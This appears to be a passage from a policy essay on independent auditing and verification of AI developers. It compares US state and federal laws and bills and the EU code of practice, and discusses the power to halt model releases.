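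These differences matter less if the contract binds buyers rather than developers, as the Accord did. For example, several large hospital groups could sign a contract with patients' organisations and a nurses' union, promising to buy transcription software only from companies that accept independent tests and fix faults by a deadline. If a hospital kept using a tool whose developer had missed the deadline, the patients' organisations could take the hospital to arbitration. Developers would not have to sign the contract, but they would have to meet its terms to sell to these hospitals.

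### Buyers, insurers and courts

Governments can set the same kind of condition on a larger scale. Under the FedRAMP programme, a company that wants to sell cloud computing to American federal agencies generally needs an independent security assessment. If AI developers faced a similar requirement, one that refused assessment would lose federal sales but could still sell to other customers.

Health care offers a precedent for relying on a non-profit. Since 1965, American hospitals have been able to qualify for payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, by passing an inspection by the Joint Commission, a private non-profit. Few hospitals can do without that money, so the Commission's findings matter a great deal to them. But hospitals pay for their own inspections, and a Wall Street Journal investigation in 2017 found that about 350 had kept their accreditation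 in 2014 while violating Medicare's rules. Inspectors also have a strong reason not to withdraw a certificate when so much money depends on it.

An insurer can respond to a bad finding by raising the premium or refusing cover. Desai describes a new product from the American accountants' institute and the AI Underwriting Company, which combines a standard security audit with quarterly tests of AI agents. Frequent retesting suits insurers because old results may no longer apply once an agent has changed. But insurers care mainly about losses they might have to pay for. An AI tutor that teaches some pupils slightly worse will probably never lead to a claim, while an epidemic could cost more than any insurer could pay. The richest developers can also cover ordinary losses themselves.

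States have also offered verified companies help in court. Connecticut's HB 5222 lets the consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs for a pilot, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026). Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* reports that the pilot lasts four years and that companies can earn seals of approval. Companies that pass can also use the result as supporting evidence in lawsuits against them.

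An early draft of a California bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have offered much more. The attorney general would have designated "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. A patient hurt by a transcription error would have had to show that the developer was careless, despite a certificate she could not easily examine.

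Legislators dropped both the presumption and the word "multistakeholder". Under the enacted version, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. This is fairer to the patient but gives companies less reason to volunteer for an audit.

### What American laws and bills require

| Law or bill | Status | Who is assessed, and how often | By whom, against what | Penalty | Role for non-commercial and community bodies |
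|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria due by January 2028 | Volunteers, with no set frequency | IVOs that the state designates, using methods they propose | An IVO can lose its designation | Charities and universities can be IVOs; the state consults labour and civil society "as appropriate" |
| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026; registration compulsory from January 2029 | No new duty to be assessed | Registered auditors, who must meet rules on independence | Removal from the register; referral to the attorney general | Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct |
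| Connecticut HB 5222 | Signed 2 June 2026 | Volunteers | Up to five approved IVOs, against state standards | No seal of approval | A university institute evaluates the pilot |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; audits from January 2028 | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, every year | An auditor with no financial interest in the developer, against the Act's rules on safety frameworks | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | A charity could be the auditor; anyone can report an incident |
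| Federal FRONTIER Act | In a House committee in September 2026 | Large developers, yearly; very large ones, continuously | Auditors check compliance with the developer's framework; licensed IVOs judge whether risks are acceptable | Up to $1 million per violation per day | None reserved |

Ohio's HB 628, still a bill when Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the field in October, would create another voluntary licence.

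The California laws mostly regulate auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out a rule against negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it. That would cover the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic during a review, but only if the review counted as an audit for compliance with state law. An earlier draft would have banned auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. SB 813 requires working groups on standards to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It doesn't require them to include consumers or workers, so a community body can ask for a place but has no right to one.

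Illinois's audit requirement is the first of its kind in the country, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law passed the state House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and an auditor to check each year that the developer has complied. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, though the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on site. The auditor signs a report on any significant departures from the rules, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

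A bad audit report carries no automatic penalty. But a developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so the audit may give the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit. Nobody else can sue for the penalty, and the Act gives injured people no new right to claim damages.

The developer has several ways to soften this arrangement:

- It writes the framework, so it can promise things that are easy to achieve.
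- It chooses and pays the auditor, although the payment cannot depend on the result.
- It can redact trade secrets even from the copy it sends the attorney general, who might have to go to court to see the rest.

The fines are also small. Even a developer that only just qualifies has revenue of about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine for a first violation.

*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the Act describes a profession that does not exist. A charity such as METR could fill part of the gap, since the Act does not require auditors to be commercial firms. But no auditor may have a financial interest in the developer, and the Act does not specify whether free use of the developer's models would count.

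Members of the public can report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that causes injury. The state must review developers' reports but is not required to review those from the public. An organisation that collected and checked the public's reports before sending them on would make them harder to ignore.

### The federal bills and pre-emption

Two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, have led the federal work. Their discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have IVOs licensed by CAISI audit developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Kalkar and colleagues write that the audits would take place twice a year and that IVOs could be sued only for wilful misconduct. That limit on liability would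 protect small charities from ruinous lawsuits, but it would also remove much of the fear of being sued, which seems to help keep financial auditors honest.

In July the pair introduced the more focused FRONTIER Act, which Kalkar and colleagues call the FRONTIER AI Act. It sets two size thresholds for developers, both measured over three years. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. The act would therefore cover a start-up that spends billions before it earns much, which the Illinois law would not.

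The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a large developer to have a yearly audit of compliance with its own framework, and a very large one to retain a licensed IVO as well. The Act improves on other laws in two ways. First, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the whole AI industry, not only of the company it assesses, so an investment from a rival developer would raise questions. Second, an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives the IVO a reason to be strict with a client that chose it, but also to recommend every conceivable precaution so that nobody can blame it later.

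The bill requires the IVO to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which takes more than technical skill. If a model might speed up the search for new medicines but also make an epidemic slightly more likely, an engineer can help estimate both effects. But how much risk is worth taking is a political question, and the bill leaves it to a licensed private organisation. Expert panels would advise the government on granting and revoking licences. The bill's sponsors could widen participation by adding patients and workers to those panels and letting them comment on how IVOs weigh benefits against risks.

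The bill would also override parts of state law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the Illinois law, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as targets. States could no longer set their own rules for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. They could still regulate how schools and hospitals use AI, and protect children. California's SB 813 would probably survive, because it imposes no duty on developers. The June draft would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Washington Examiner quotes the conservative Republican Chip Roy calling pre-emption a "non-starter".

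The exchange looks favourable for oversight of catastrophic risk. A federal law would cover more developers, set minimum requirements for their frameworks and impose much larger fines. But states that have already acted could no longer go further if federal officials enforced the law weakly.

In September the bill was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers have passed it. The Illinois law remains in place, and it already allows a developer to comply through an equivalent federal regime if one is created.

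### The European code of practice

While officials were drafting the EU's code, Soder and Oueslati argued that external assessment should be the default and that a developer should be exempt only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. They pointed out that EU law already requires outside checks of boilers and syringes.

The final code comes close to this. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test any model that poses systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. External testing is not required if the model is at least as safe as a similar model that has already been through the process. It is also not required if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but the developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

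A developer could misuse either exception. It makes the first judgement about whether two models are similar enough, and it could offer terms that no serious evaluator would accept and then report that its search had failed. Soder and Oueslati wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, which would let officials ask accredited evaluators why they had declined.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. But a developer that does not sign still has to comply with the AI Act in some other way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their annual worldwide turnover (about 11 days' revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

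Outsiders can prompt the Commission to act. An official panel of independent scientists can send it a formal alert about a model, and a company that builds on a model can complain to it about the developer. A maker of hospital software, for example, could file a complaint about errors that patients' groups had found.

### The power to halt a release

The FRONTIER Act would give the US Secretary of Commerce a similar power, but in narrower circumstances. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement, or for 90 days on a written finding, renewable only with a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation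 per day, more than twice the daily revenue of a company that just qualifies as very large.

Supporters at the Foundation for American Innovation like that the government would intervene only when the danger was imminent, which limits political interference with ordinary releases. But a developer cannot take back published weights, so by the time a risk looks imminent the government may have nothing left to halt. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how stock exchanges stop trading when prices fall to a level fixed in advance, so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. Legislators could similarly write a danger level for models into the rules. If an IVO found that a model had passed it, the release would wait, say, ten days while the Secretary decided.

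Some campaigners would prefer to give an independent body this power directly, since a government may be slow or too close to the industry. But a private body that can shut down a product needs to justify its authority to do so. The garment Accord faced this problem in Bangladesh. It had a contract with major brands but no mandate from Bangladeshi voters, and factory owners resented that a foreign-run organisation could end their business with those brands. In 2018 the country's High Court ordered the Accord to close its local office, after a factory owner it had cut off brought a case. A settlement the following year led to a new Bangladeshi council of factory owners, brands and unions taking over the inspections.

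Competition law is a further obstacle, particularly for a body with developers on its board. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a non-profit, liable for helping to exclude a company from its market. Volunteers with ties to a competitor had used the society's name to suggest that the company's boiler safety device was dangerous. In 2015 the same court ruled that a state dental board run mostly by dentists was not immune from competition law when it drove cheaper teeth-whitening providers out of business, because the state had not actively supervised the board. An AI standards body that let three developers delay a fourth would risk a similar case.

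The pacing framework that the state legislators want carries a similar antitrust risk, since rivals would be agreeing to slow down together. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has already said he is suspicious of requests for an exemption. A charity with no developers on its board faces much less risk if it publishes a finding and lets each customer decide how to respond.

The best reply to both objections is to let the independent body supply evidence and leave the order to a public authority. Voters can remove a government, and a developer can challenge its order in court. But the authority may ignore the evidence. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, cannot ground an aircraft type. However, when it sends the Secretary of Transportation a safety recommendation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days. By the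 Board's own count, recipients have acted on about four in five of its recommendations.

An AI law could copy this with a much shorter deadline. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to explain every order and report to Congress on the use of the power, but the sponsors' summary mentions no duty to explain a decision not to act. The bill's route for urgent referrals is also open only to IVOs. Legislators could let a multi-stakeholder body refer findings too, including findings about serious but not catastrophic harm, and require the Secretary to publish an answer within two weeks.
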